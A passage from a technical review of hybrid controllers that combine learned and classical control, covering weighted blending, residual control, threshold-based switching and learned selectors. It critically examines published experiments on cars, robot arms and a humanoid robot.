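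The last row of the table comes from a broader test with 25 starting positions and the five trained networks, 125 runs in all. A run counted as diverged if the car strayed more than 1 metre from the path. The blend diverged in the same three runs as the learned controller, and MPC never diverged.

Three of the 125 runs failed, or 2.4 percent. All three started with the car 0.4 metres off the path and heading further away at 0.10 radians, both the limits of the training range. Ten runs started this way, so their failure rate was 30 percent. Two of the five networks accounted for all three failures.

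### How much the classical controller can correct

A short calculation explains why MPC could not rescue these runs. At λ = 12, its share of the command is 1/13. Even at full steering it contributes only

0.4 / 13 ≈ 0.031 radians

According to Tatari, the learned controller's command in the failed runs was stuck at the steering limit in the wrong direction, so it contributed 0.369 radians to the combined command. Even if MPC commands full steering the other way, the car steers 0.338 radians in the wrong direction, which is 85 percent of the maximum.

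For the classical controller to at least cancel a learned command of 0.4 radians in the wrong direction, its own contribution must be as large:

(1 − w) · |u_classical| ≥ w · 0.4

This requires a weight w of at most 0.5 if the classical controller commands full steering, and at most 0.2 if it commands only 0.1 radians. At w = 0.5, two opposite full commands cancel and leave the wheels straight, which does not correct a car that is already heading away from the path.

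The limit on the final steering angle does not help either, because full steering in the wrong direction is within that limit. MPC's limit on how fast the steering may change applies only to its own command, not to the blended one. Tatari states that the blend is not a predictive safety filter, which would change the learned command whenever the model predicted a violation.

The learned controller never failed in the tuning task, so a weight could not score better by preventing failures. Repeating the sweep on the ten dangerous starts would have shown whether a smaller learned share prevents the divergences and how much it reduces ordinary accuracy, but Tatari did not report such a test. The equal average is an attractive candidate because it kept so much of the improvement, but it is unknown whether it would have prevented these divergences.

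As a remedy, Tatari proposes varying λ while driving. The car would reduce the learned controller's share to 0.5 or even 0.09 when its errors approach the edge of the training range, when its motion no longer matches the model, or when other vehicles report a slippery road. By the calculation above, 0.5 is the borderline for MPC to overrule the learned controller. At 0.09, MPC can overrule it, because MPC can contribute up to 0.364 radians and the learned controller at most 0.036.

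### Weights that change with the track

In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) had already tried variable weights on a real vehicle, a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They started from the Simplex architecture and blended the two controllers' steering angles to avoid the abrupt change in command when the verified controller takes over.

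The learned controller is a neural network that computes a steering angle from a camera image and the car's speed. The team trained it on 6,000 images from human driving on two indoor tracks. The classical controller detects the lane markings by standard image processing and picks one of three steering angles: straight ahead, 30 degrees left or 30 degrees right. The classical controller is not safe in the usual Simplex sense, since in ten laps at 0.65 m/s it left the track 10 times in the curves, compared with 8 times for the network. At 0.35 m/s it left the track once.

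A learning algorithm called Q-learning sets the weights and the speed. It keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run reward for every action in every situation. A situation consists of the current weights, the speed and the two steering commands. An action raises or lowers the network's share by 0.05 or leaves it alone, and does the same for speed in small steps, which gives nine combinations. The reward is

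r = v · (1 − t)

where v is the speed and t measures how far the car seems to have strayed. It is 0 if the lane detector sees both lane markings and 1/2 if it sees one. If it sees neither, t is large enough to turn the reward into a heavy penalty. The car learned these values in runs of 1,000 steps, starting each run with equal weights.

| Track segment | Learned share, variable | Learned share, fixed |
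|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Approaching a curve | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| In a curve | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The fixed weights, which a person found by trial and error, served as a comparison. When the two controllers disagreed by more than a threshold, the car used these weights and slowed down. Otherwise, the network steered alone and the car sped up.

With variable weights, the car left the track 3 times in ten laps at 0.65 m/s. Overall, Ramakrishna and colleagues report 60 percent fewer departures than with the network alone, at about 0.4 m/s. The conference version, *Augmenting learning components for safety in resource constrained autonomous robots* (2019), gives a 40 percent reduction for a simpler weighting based on comparing the two commands, so most of the benefit came without learned weights. If the network alone leaves the track 8 times, the two methods differ by one or two departures,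 which could be chance.

The test was also fairly easy, because the car learned its weights on the same track where the team counted the departures, and some of the network's training images came from there too. The lane detector is one of the constituents and also supplies the reward. If it mistakes a crease in the track for a lane marking, it sends a wrong command and the learning algorithm still receives a good reward.

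On the car's small computer, one controller needed about 80 milliseconds per decision, while the dynamic blend needed 130 because it runs two. The team estimated that the car must travel no more than 9 centimetres per decision to get safely through a curve, which limits its top speed to about 1.1 m/s with one controller and 0.7 m/s with the blend. The extra work also overheated the computer. When the team moved part of the work to a nearby laptop or desktop over Wi-Fi, the added delay lowered the average speed from 0.42 to 0.34 m/s.

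With a share of 20 percent, the lane detector's 30-degree command contributes 6 degrees to the steering angle. This is sensible for such a crude signal, but it is too little to stop the network from steering sharply the wrong way. The weights also adapt slowly. Lowering the network's share from 0.95 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05 takes nine decisions, or more than a second, during which the car travels three quarters of a metre at top speed.

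Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore restrict the method to soft constraints, such as staying on an indoor track, which a system may violate with a penalty. They aimed to extend it in future work to hard constraints, such as staying on a mountain road.

A controller can also set the weights by comparing predictions with measurements, as multiple-model methods do in classical control. *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) trains one policy for each of several simulated versions of a plant. While the real plant runs, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that a mixture of predictions fits the observed behaviour, then uses the same weights to mix the policies' commands. An engineer can add a policy without retraining a network to compute the weights.

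The method is mathematically guaranteed to predict, on average over time, almost as well as the best fixed weights. But the paper notes that this does not imply a stable plant. As the earlier examples show, even weights that describe a plant perfectly can mix two stabilising controllers into an unstable one.

### Adding a correction instead of sharing the command

In residual control, the classical command keeps its full strength and a network adds a correction r:

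u = u_classical + r

Any blend can also be written as the classical command plus a correction, because w · u_learned + (1 − w) · u_classical equals u_classical + w · (u_learned − u_classical). Residual control differs from blending two separately trained controllers because its network trains with the classical controller already in the loop, and so encounters the states that the combination reaches.

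Residual control also changes which controller has more influence when the two disagree, if the designer caps the correction. Suppose Tatari's car used MPC plus a correction of at most 0.1 radians. If MPC commanded full steering one way and the network applied its largest correction the other way, the car would still steer 0.3 radians in MPC's direction. However, a capped network may be unable to correct a large error by the classical controller.

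Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Residual MPC*, applied the idea to the legs of a humanoid robot weighing about 25 kilograms. Their MPC uses a simplified model of the body and a fixed schedule of footsteps, and leaves out collisions between the robot's own limbs. A small network observes the robot's state, the phase of the step and a single number from MPC, the value of its solution. Both run 100 times a second. The torque at the joints is

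τ = τ_MPC + 0.1 · τ_network

The network chooses target positions for the joints, and a spring-and-damper formula converts them into the torques τ_network. In training, this worked much better than having the network output torques directly. A third version, in which the network adjusts the joint positions chosen by MPC, did about as well. The team rejected it because the network would be adjusting nonsensical positions whenever MPC failed to find a solution.

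The network had almost no effect at first, so training began with a robot that could already walk. As a result, the network learned more per simulated step, but each step took far longer because the computer had to solve an MPC problem for every simulated robot. A thousand rounds of training took three to four hours, compared with half an hour for a network that learned to walk without MPC.

The combination followed a wider range of commanded speeds than MPC alone, about 78 percent wider for walking forward and backward, 12 percent for walking sideways and 9 percent for turning. During fast turns, MPC made the robot's knees collide. Because the reward penalized such collisions, the network learned to avoid them by raising the body and changing the swing of the legs. With the combination, the robot also walked over uneven ground and followed step patterns that had not occurred in training,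 while with MPC alone it soon fell.

A network trained without MPC reached a similar range of speeds, but it made the simulated robot tap its feet rapidly and glide across the floor. Jeon and colleagues think this gait exploits errors in the simulator's physics and would be unlikely to work on a real robot. The comparison somewhat favours the residual design, because both networks were trained with the same short list of rewards. The team deliberately left out the extra rewards that designers usually add to produce a natural gait when they train a network from scratch.

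Shortly before a foot touched the ground, the network's corrective torques pointed almost exactly opposite to those of MPC. This makes sense because MPC assumes that the foot lands on schedule, and on uneven ground it may land early or late. An averaging rule would have treated the two torques as complete commands and split the difference, whereas the network had learned how much of the MPC torque to cancel and when.

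The formula puts no cap on the network's output, so the correction can exceed a tenth of the classical torque despite the factor of 0.1. A serious mistake by the network could therefore outweigh the classical controller's command. The team tested the real robot walking forward, walking sideways and turning, but avoided fast turns and other manoeuvres that could have damaged it. The results on knee collisions and uneven ground come only from simulation.

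## Switching by scenario with a fixed rule

At every step, a scenario-dependent hybrid compares a measured quantity s with a threshold θ and sets the blending weight to

w = 1 if s > θ, and w = 0 otherwise

or the other way round if the learned controller is the better one at small values of s. The rule needs no training and takes one comparison per step, and an engineer can tell in advance which controller will be in command in any given state. The difficulty lies in choosing s and θ, and in deciding which controller belongs on which side.

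### Building a rule

The designer first has to find out in which states each constituent controller does well, which measures over whole runs do not show. Song and colleagues worked from such measures and their falsification results, so they were partly guessing when they inferred that a controller with better averages would do better in a particular situation. The evaluation scripts in the benchmark's *Replication Package* save the results of each of the 100 runs as well as the averages, so anyone who repeats the work could at least compare two controllers input by input.

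The next step is to find a variable that separates these states early enough to switch controllers. Sometimes the task supplies one. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) controlled a pendulum on a cart with two learned policies, one to swing it up and one to balance it near the top. In the benchmark, both controllers can do the whole task, so it is much less obvious when to switch between them.

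The switching threshold is a compromise. In fuel control, for example, μ is the relative deviation of the air-to-fuel ratio from its target of 14.7. Its hard limit is 0.2, so the ratio must stay between 11.76 and 17.64. The classical controller has the smaller mean error and the learned one the smaller peaks, which suggests using the classical controller while μ is small and the learned one when it grows. A threshold of 0.2 would bring in the learned controller only once μ had reached the limit, while a threshold close to zero would keep it running nearly all the time and lose the benefit of the classical controller's smaller mean error. How far below 0.2 the threshold should be depends on how fast μ can rise and how quickly the learned controller can reduce it. Designers who use a verified fallback controller calculate the threshold from the states in which the fallback can still keep the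 plant safe, but Song and colleagues set their thresholds by hand.

Song and colleagues advise designing each switching rule specifically for the two controllers it combines. This matters more for learned controllers than for classical ones, because retraining can change a learned controller's weaknesses. Tatari trained five steering networks in the same way, and only two ever diverged. A threshold that works for one network may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

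### The benchmark's four rules

The project's website explains the reasoning behind each hybrid. The table lists the strengths the team saw in each component controller and the variable used to choose between them.

| Plant | Strengths of the constituents | Switching variable |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | MPC: mean error. DDPG: falsification | Gap to the car ahead |
| Fuel control | PI and feedforward: mean error. DDPG: peak error | Deviation μ |
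| Chemical reactor | Classical: mean error. TD3: peak error and falsification | "Condenser pressure deviation" |
| Water tank | DDPG: peak error. TD3: steady state | Not stated |

The reactor's entry can't be right, because the reactor has no condenser. The website also lists the reactor's classical controller as PID, while the paper lists it as MPC. The steam condenser, another of the nine plants, does have a PID controller and a target pressure, so the team probably mixed up the two descriptions. The actual switching variable is most likely the deviation of the reactor's concentration from its target, since the hard limit applies to that deviation.

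The water tank results have a smaller inconsistency. DDPG has the better peak error on the website, but the better mean error in *rq1 performance* and the paper. A switching rule would therefore use DDPG after an upset if it were based on the website, or in calm conditions if it were based on the other two sources.

The website states only for cruise control which controller drives on each side of the threshold. The learned controller drives when the gap is larger than the threshold, and the classical controller when it is smaller.

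### Who should drive close to the car ahead?

The rule for cruise control seems backwards. It switches to the classical controller when the gap is short and the car is closest to violating the safe distance, but falsification made the classical controller violate that distance in 21 of 120 trials and the learned controller in only 2.

According to the website, the learned controller handles large gaps because it puts extra weight on the safe distance, and the classical controller then minimises the average error at small gaps. But a controller that is good at keeping its distance is most useful when the gap is small. The claim about average error is also doubtful, because the paper's error measure counts only speeds above the set speed. A car with a small gap is usually following a slower car, so its error is zero with either controller.

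The gap is also an imperfect measure of danger, since the safe distance of 10 + 1.4 · v metres grows with the car's own speed. Suppose the threshold is 45 metres (the paper does not give the real value). At 30 m/s the safe distance is 52 metres, so a car with a gap of 48 metres is 4 metres too close, but the rule keeps the learned controller because the gap is above the threshold. At 15 m/s the safe distance is 31 metres, so a car with a gap of 40 metres has 9 metres to spare, but the rule switches to the classical controller.

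A fixed gap also stops matching the safe distance when someone changes the settings. The 1.4 seconds in the formula is a parameter in the MathWorks model, and raising it to 2 seconds increases the safe distance at 30 m/s from 52 to 70 metres.

A better rule would switch according to the margin, which is the gap minus the current safe distance. This needs no new sensor, because the controllers already receive the set speed, the gap, the relative speed, the safe distance and the car's own speed, according to the benchmark's page *concrete example*. But the margin doesn't account for how fast the gap is closing. With 5 metres to spare, a car travelling as fast as the one ahead can hold its speed, while a car closing at 6 m/s uses up its margin in less than a second unless it slows down. A rule that used both the margin and the closing speed could distinguish these cases.

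### Thirteen failures in cruise control

The scenario-dependent cruise-control hybrid violated the safe distance in 13 of 120 falsification trials, which used four search algorithms.

| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Annealing | SOAR | Total of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| DDPG alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Scenario-dependent hybrid | 0 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 13 |

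The hybrid's failures look very much like those of MPC. CMA-ES found most of the failures in both, but it never made the learned controller fail. The drop from 21 to 13 could be chance, but the difference between 13 and 2 is too large for that. The hybrid may fail like MPC because the rule puts MPC in control when the gap is short, so inputs that make MPC fail on its own can make the hybrid fail too.

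This explanation is an inference that the published results do not test. The failures could also come from the handover, if the learned controller approaches the car ahead quickly and leaves MPC in a state that MPC would have avoided on its own. The similar pattern across the search algorithms makes the first explanation somewhat more likely but doesn't rule out the second.

Two simple checks would help decide between them. One is to record which controller was active in the seconds before each violation. The other is to swap which controller runs on each side of the threshold and repeat the search. The models and search tools are public, and a simulation of this hybrid took about 2.5 seconds on the team's hardware, so all 120 trials would take at most 25 hours.

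The hybrid did better on ordinary random inputs. Song and colleagues report that its mean error compared well with the classical controller's, and that random switching and averaging did not do as well. If the threshold was high, MPC would have been in control most of the time, which could explain both the good mean error and the MPC-like failures.

### Fuel control, the reactor and the water tank

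In fuel control, no search found a violation by the scenario-dependent hybrid, although the classical controller alone had failed in 20 trials. If the learned controller takes over when μ is large, as its small peaks suggest, then the controller that is harder to break is active near the limit, the reverse of the arrangement in cruise control. The switching variable is also a better choice than in cruise control, because the requirement limits μ itself and the limit is fixed.

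The reactor's hybrid controller failed in 25 trials, compared with 118 for the classical controller and none for the learned controller alone. Song and colleagues found that the hybrid didn't stand out in its other results either, and they suggest on the website that the switching logic may have been inappropriate. The threshold may have been too close to the limit of 0.5, so that the learned controller took over too late.

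The count of 25 is probably too low. In the trials that found a violation, the search needed about 190 of its 300 simulations on average, compared with fewer than 60 for the classical controller alone. Since successful searches needed so many simulations, others probably reached the limit shortly before they would have found a violation.

In the water tank, the scenario-dependent hybrid never failed, and the original PID controller was the only controller tested that did. On random inputs, the scenario-dependent and averaging hybrids did significantly better than the random-switching hybrids.

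### All methods compared

The next table adds up the violations the four algorithms found for every hybrid in the benchmark. Each entry is out of 120 trials.

| Plant | Constituents alone | Scenario | Random, 0.1 s | Random, 1 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | MPC 21, DDPG 2 | 13 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Fuel control | PI and feedforward 20, DDPG 0 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor | MPC 118, TD3 0 | 25 | 0 | 90 | 1 |
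| Water tank | DDPG 0, TD3 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, scenario-dependent switching was not the best method on any plant, except where it tied with others at zero failures. It had the most failures of the four hybrids in cruise control and the second most in the reactor. Random switching with short holds had the fewest failures overall, 2 in 480 trials, followed by averaging with 7 and scenario-dependent switching with 38.

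Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the scenario-dependent approach outperforms the other two in most cases, and they recommend it because it can respond to the state of the system. They also base this conclusion on mean error, peak error and the other measures from the random runs, so the table does not refute it. But their discussion of the results clearly supports it only for cruise control, where the rule gave the best mean error. They rate averaging just as highly for the water tank, name no winner for fuel control, and praise the averaging hybrid for its peak error in the reactor.

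The right weight for each measure depends on the plant. An engineer who wants a smooth ride and has a separate emergency brake might accept more violations of a generous safe distance to get a smaller mean error. Without the brake, the smaller error doesn't justify 13 failures instead of 2.

No hybrid in the table had fewer failures than the better of the two controllers it combined. The fast random hybrid in cruise control had 2, the same as DDPG. Someone who cared only about the hard limit could therefore have used the learned controller alone.

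This result is only weak evidence against switching, because the test left almost no room for improvement. On three of the four plants, the better constituent never failed, so a hybrid could at best match it. In cruise control, the better constituent failed 2 times in 120, so a hybrid could have done better, but the difference would have been too small to distinguish from chance. A fairer test of whether switching can make a plant safer would use two constituents that both fail regularly, but on different inputs.

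### How far the benchmark's results reach

The team built one rule per plant by hand and does not report trying other thresholds, so the results apply only to these four rules. A poor result could come from a bad threshold, the wrong switching variable or assigning the controllers to the wrong sides of the threshold, rather than from scenario-dependent switching in general. The comparison with averaging is uneven because an equal average requires none of these choices.

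As with the single controllers, the ranking also depends on the search algorithm. In cruise control, Nelder–Mead found no failures with the scenario-dependent hybrid and 4 in 30 trials with averaging, so on its results alone the scenario-dependent hybrid would rank as the safest of the four. CMA-ES found 11 failures with the scenario-dependent hybrid and at most 1 with any other hybrid. In the reactor, the two algorithms in Breach made the scenario-dependent hybrid fail in 4 of 60 trials, and the two in S-TaLiRo made it fail in 21 of 60. The totals in the table therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of four algorithms.

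All of the results come from simulations that kept each plant's parameters at their documented values. Song and colleagues note that a system can behave differently with other parameters, and that their findings may not apply to other systems. Fixed thresholds are especially vulnerable to such differences because they don't adjust to a heavier car or weaker brakes, while a feedback controller can partly compensate.

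### A robot arm that changes controller near its joint limits

Unlike the benchmark, a more recent experiment includes a hybrid that beats both of its constituents and a test of many thresholds. *Extreme Motion Generation via Hybrid Null-Space Control for Straight-Line Path Following* concerns a robot arm with a fixed base that has to move a pen-shaped tool along a straight line for as long as possible. Welding and coating involve this kind of motion, and a longer stroke lets the robot cover a larger area without being moved. A run ends when a joint reaches its limit or the tool leaves the line or tilts too far.

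The arm has seven joints, and keeping the tool tip on the line uses only three degrees of freedom. The other four let the arm change posture while the tip follows its path. Both controllers use the same formula to move the tip and differ only in how they use these four remaining degrees of freedom.

The classical controller combines three aims: stay in postures from which the arm can easily move in the required direction, keep each joint near the middle of its range, and keep the tool's tilt within bounds. It considers only the current step, so it can move the arm into a posture that blocks progress later. The learned controller is a network trained with PPO and rewarded at each step for the distance gained along the line. Because the rewards stop when a run ends, the network learns to choose postures that keep the run going. But few training samples come from postures close to the joint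 limits, and the network is least reliable there.

The switching variable follows directly from this weakness. For each joint, the hybrid divides the distance from the middle of the joint's range by half the range, and takes the largest of the seven results:

ρ = the largest of |q_i − middle_i| / (half the range of joint i)

A ρ of 0 means that every joint is centred, and 1 means that at least one is at its limit. The classical controller takes over when ρ reaches 0.98, and the learned controller returns when ρ falls below 0.94. For a joint that can turn 2 radians either way, these thresholds are about 2 and 7 degrees from the limit. The gap between them prevents rapid switching between the controllers.

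The study compares the controllers on 10,000 tasks, sorted by how long a path the arm could achieve. The table gives the average path length in metres.

| Tasks | Number | Classical | Learned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,642 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 4,795 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Difficult | 2,563 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The paper emphasises that the hybrid's paths were 27 percent longer than the classical controller's. The learned controller alone achieved two thirds of this improvement, and the hybrid's paths were about 8 percent longer than the learned controller's. The learned controller's advantage disappeared on the difficult tasks, where the arm has little room to move before it reaches a limit. This agrees with the reasoning behind the rule.

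The breakdown by difficulty slightly favours the hybrid, because the study used the hybrid's best runs to decide which tasks were easy. The averages over all tasks do not have this bias. The classical controller was a reasonable baseline, since a search over 39 settings of its weights found none that was meaningfully better across all tasks.

Here is how the result changed with the thresholds. The first six rows use the same value for both directions.

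| Classical takes over at | Learned returns below | Switches per run | Path length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.50 | 0.534 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 0.556 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.97 | 0.571 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.65 | 0.573 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.43 | 0.572 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.563 |
| 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.571 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.567 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the classical controller takes over so early that the hybrid is hardly better than the learned controller alone. Between 0.95 and 0.98 the path length changes by only 2 millimetres, so the designer doesn't have to find the exact optimum. Most of the benefit comes from the edge of the range, since using the classical controller only above 0.99 already lengthens the average path from 0.53 to 0.563 metres. Separate thresholds for the two directions cut the number of switches by more than two thirds and shorten the path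 by about a millimetre.

Like the rule for cruise control, the robot arm's rule uses the classical controller near the limit. The arm's learned controller is weaker there for a known reason, and the threshold sweep confirms that replacing it helps. For cruise control, the falsification results were evidence against using the classical controller near the limit. The arm's two controllers are also easier to swap, because the formula that keeps the tool on its line stays the same when the controller changes.

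The experiment measures how long the arm can keep going, and every run continues until something reaches a limit. It therefore supports switching as a way to improve average performance, but provides little evidence about how often a hybrid would break a hard limit it is supposed to respect. Switching also helped less than a separate network that chose the arm's starting posture. That network lengthened the hybrid's average path by 9 centimetres compared with two simpler ways of choosing the posture, while switching added 2 to 4 centimetres to the learned controller's path, depending on the starting posture.

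## Switching by a learned selector

How well a fixed rule works is limited by the measurement and threshold its designer chose. In *Monolithic vs. hybrid controller for multi-objective Sim-to-Real learning*, Dag, Angleraud and colleagues (2021) gave a robot arm two learned policies, one for reaching a target and one for avoiding a moving obstacle. A rule switched to the second whenever the obstacle came too close. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the hybrid balanced successes against collisions better than a single policy trained for both aims. On the real robot, though, the collision rate ranged from 10 to 70 percent across five obstacle paths, with ten runs per path. Like the benchmark's rule for cruise control, this one uses distance alone and does not account for whether the gap is closing.

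A learned selector is a function, often a small neural network, that maps measurements to a choice of constituent controller. Training it replaces the work of adding variables, such as an obstacle's direction and speed, to a switching rule by hand.

The smallest step toward a learned selector is to keep the threshold and learn its value. *Learning When to Switch* (Tava, 2025) does this for an agent that explores mazes with two navigation policies. Q-learning adapts the switching point during each run, using the share of the maze covered so far and the distance to the goal. The agent did better than with either policy alone or with a fixed threshold of 40 percent, though a better fixed threshold might have narrowed the gap.

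Other designs learn the whole choice of controller. *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits* (Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues, 2020) learns it while the hybrid is running. *SIEGE* (2023) trains a selector, called a coordinator, in simulation. *Control-Informed Neural Network for Controller Selection* (Fényes, Hegedűs and Gáspár) also trains a selector in simulation, for car steering. *Multi-CALF* (Malaniya, Bolychev and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice using value estimates left over from training the constituent controllers.

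| Design | What the selector observes | What trains it | Constituents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gohari and colleagues | Features from the constituents' own networks | Reward and safety cost after each step | Two learned policies |
| *SIEGE* | State of the plant, in one version also predicted robustness values | Reward with a very large penalty for violations | Several learned policies |
| Fényes and colleagues | Motion of the car, tracking errors, the road ahead and the four proposed commands | Reward for accuracy, gentle steering and long runs | Four model-based controllers |
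| Malaniya and colleagues | Estimated long-run value of the state under each policy | No training of its own | Two learned policies |

None of the four combines a learned controller with a classical one, so they are better evidence about selectors than about the hybrids in the benchmark.

### A bandit with two objectives

In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only that option's reward. It has to balance trying uncertain options against using the one with the best rewards so far. Gohari and colleagues use a safe controller and a high-performing one as the options, and their reward has two parts, task progress and safety.

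The method assumes that each part of the payoff is a linear function of the context, a list of numbers computed from the current state and the controller, plus noise. At every control step the algorithm

1. estimates the coefficients of these functions from all payoffs so far, by least squares;
2. adds a bonus to each estimate that grows with its uncertainty, so that rarely used controllers get a chance;
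3. computes the largest amount by which each controller falls behind the other on either objective;
4. picks the controller for which this loss is smallest.

The algorithm's safety decision depends on how the designer scales the progress and safety scores. Suppose controller A would score 0 on progress and 1 on safety, and controller B would score 2 on progress and 0 on safety. Choosing A loses 2 on progress and choosing B loses 1 on safety, so the algorithm picks B, which is less safe. If the designer tripled the weight of safety, choosing B would lose 3 on safety and the algorithm would pick A.

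Gohari and colleagues prove that the average "Pareto regret" per step goes to zero. Under this measure, a choice is a mistake only if the other controller was at least as good on both objectives and better on one, so neither choice in the example is a mistake. A hybrid that always ran the less safe controller would have no regret if that controller always earned the higher reward. The measure also compares the controllers only in the states that the hybrid reaches, so it does not include the harm of steering into a state from which both controllers do poorly.

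The tests used three simulated tasks in Safety Gym, a public test bed where robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The hybrid earned more reward than the safe controller and had a lower safety cost than the high-performing one, but random switching might well give an intermediate result too. As evidence that the algorithm does better than chance, Gohari and colleagues report that it avoided the dominated controller more than half the time. But if neither controller dominates at some steps, and those steps count as correct, random switching would also score above one half. A run with random switching would have shown whether the learned selector does better.

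### SIEGE's coordinator against voting and averaging

*SIEGE* compares six ways of combining several learned controllers, trained with different algorithms and reward functions so that they would behave differently. Two of the six, averaging and majority voting, need no information about the plant. Majority voting sorts the controllers' commands into ranges and takes the mean of the commands in the range that has the most.

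Two more strategies use an abstract model of the plant, much like Mosaic's, to predict how well the plant would satisfy each requirement after a given command. The first discards any command for which the model predicts a violation and takes the remaining command with the best total prediction. The second averages the best few commands.

In the last two strategies, a coordinator trained by reinforcement learning picks one of the constituent controllers' commands. One version observes only the plant's state, and the other also receives the abstract model's predictions. The reward weights all requirements equally and subtracts a very large penalty for any violation. The team had tried the same reward on single controllers, but none handled all the requirements. Choosing among a few reasonable commands may be easier to learn than computing one from scratch.

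On all five simulated plants, which included cruise control and lane keeping, the coordinators did best on the most important requirements. The team attributes this to errors in the abstract model, which is accurate on average but can be badly wrong in rare situations. A rule that relies on the model then picks a poor command, while a coordinator may have been trained on such situations.

The comparison favors the coordinator, which was trained on the same plant with a reward built from the requirements, while voting and averaging involve no training. This training also has to be repeated, and SIEGE's own *Replication Package* contains separately trained coordinators for each plant. An average needs no training when an engineer replaces one of its controllers.

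### A learned choice among four steering controllers

Fényes and colleagues use a learned selector to switch between four classical controllers, whereas hybrids usually include a learned controller. The Stanley controller steers by a geometric formula and works best at low speed. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is designed for one fixed model of the car. A linear parameter-varying (LPV) controller adapts to measured conditions such as speed. The fourth, an ultra-local-model controller, estimates how the real car differs from its model and corrects for that.

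The selector is a DDPG network with 21 inputs and three hidden layers of 48 neurons. It returns four numbers between 0 and 1, each a prediction of how well one controller will do on the stretch of road ahead, and the controller with the highest number steers. The reward is

R = −a₁ · (steering rate)² − a₂ · (steering angle)² + a₃ · T² − a₄ · (sideways error)²

where T is how long the simulation lasts and the a's are weights. A run stops if the car points more than 90 degrees away from its path. The penalty on steering rate discourages switches that make the wheels jerk.

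| Test | Controllers used | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian Formula 1 track, low speed | Stanley, LPV | Stanley at about 5 m/s with a bend ahead, otherwise LPV |
| Same track, 16 to 23 m/s | Ultra-local model, LPV | Stanley never chosen |
| Slippery road | Ultra-local model, LPV | Ultra-local model more than 80 percent of the time |

These choices are reasonable because, for example, the LPV controller receives no information about the slippery surface, while the ultra-local model can detect the change in the car's behaviour. In the first two tests, the car stayed within about 0.4 metres of its path.

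Fényes and colleagues conclude that the selector picks the best controller for the circumstances, but they report no runs with a single controller. The LPV controller would have been the obvious comparison because all three tests used it. If it had stayed within 0.4 metres by itself, the selector would have added nothing on the race track. The training also covered the slippery road's friction level, so the tests do not show how the selector behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

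They also state, without proof, that this way of switching guarantees stability. Switching between systems that are each stable can still produce instability, as the two matrices A1 and A2 showed. A penalty on jerky steering makes harmful switching less likely but does not rule it out.

### Multi-CALF and its guarantee

Malaniya and colleagues offer a proof. Their hybrid combines a base policy, trained for reward, with an alternative policy that is guaranteed to bring the plant from any starting state to a goal region in the long run with probability at least 1 − ε.

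For each policy, the algorithm remembers the critic's best estimate so far in the run, v†, and computes the relative improvement of the current estimate v:

(v − v†) / v†

Dividing by v† makes the two critics comparable even if their estimates differ in scale. If the base policy shows the larger relative improvement, it gets the next step with probability

ρ_t = p · λ^t

where t is the step number, p is at most 1 and λ is less than 1. In all other cases the alternative policy acts.

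The guarantee holds because the probabilities ρ_t shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so with probability 1 the base policy acts only a finite number of times. After its last action, the alternative policy stays in control. That policy reaches the goal from any state with probability at least 1 − ε, so the hybrid does too.

This proof doesn't use the comparison of the critics. It would also hold for a selector that always preferred the worse policy, because the schedule eventually removes the selector's influence. With the tested settings, p = 0.8 and λ = 0.99, the base policy acts on average for at most 0.8 / (1 − 0.99) = 80 steps in a run of 1,000, and for less than one step after step 500.

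The long-run guarantee does not limit what happens on the way to the goal. A second theorem adds a bound on how far the plant can stray, under further assumptions:

- the base policy's critic is continuous, and its estimate is high only within a bounded region;
- the base policy never acts in a state that its critic rates below the starting state;
- the plant can move only a limited distance in one step;
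- the alternative policy keeps the distance to the goal below a known curve that falls over time, again with probability at least 1 − ε.

The resulting bound can be larger than the limit an engineer cares about. The proof also seems to have a gap, because the alternative policy starts afresh after each intervention by the base policy, and each start could violate the curve with probability ε. With ε at 1 percent and 80 independent starts, the chance of at least one violation could reach 55 percent, compared with the 1 percent given in the theorem for the whole run.

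The experiment does not test the guarantee. It uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward as fast as possible, so there is no goal region to reach and stay in. A policy trained with PPO serves as the guaranteed policy, but Malaniya and colleagues give no proof that it has the required property. The hybrid's average return was 1,719, compared with 1,684 for PPO and 1,632 for the TD3 base policy. The improvement of 35 over PPO is smaller than the hybrid's standard deviation, which was 54, compared with about 7 for each of the two policies alone.

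### An unverified component at the point of decision

The main objection to learned selectors is that they put an unverified component in a role that safety depends on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the safety of a Simplex design as depending on two verified parts, the baseline controller and the logic that decides when to use it. A learned selector replaces that logic, so even a perfectly safe classical controller gives no protection in a run where the selector fails to choose it.

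The selector may also fail at the same time as the learned controller, because both depend on training data. Suppose the learned controller is dangerous in 2 percent of situations and the selector misses 5 percent of dangers. If the two failures are independent, they coincide in 0.1 percent of situations. If the selector misses exactly the unfamiliar situations in which the controller is dangerous, they coincide in up to 2 percent.

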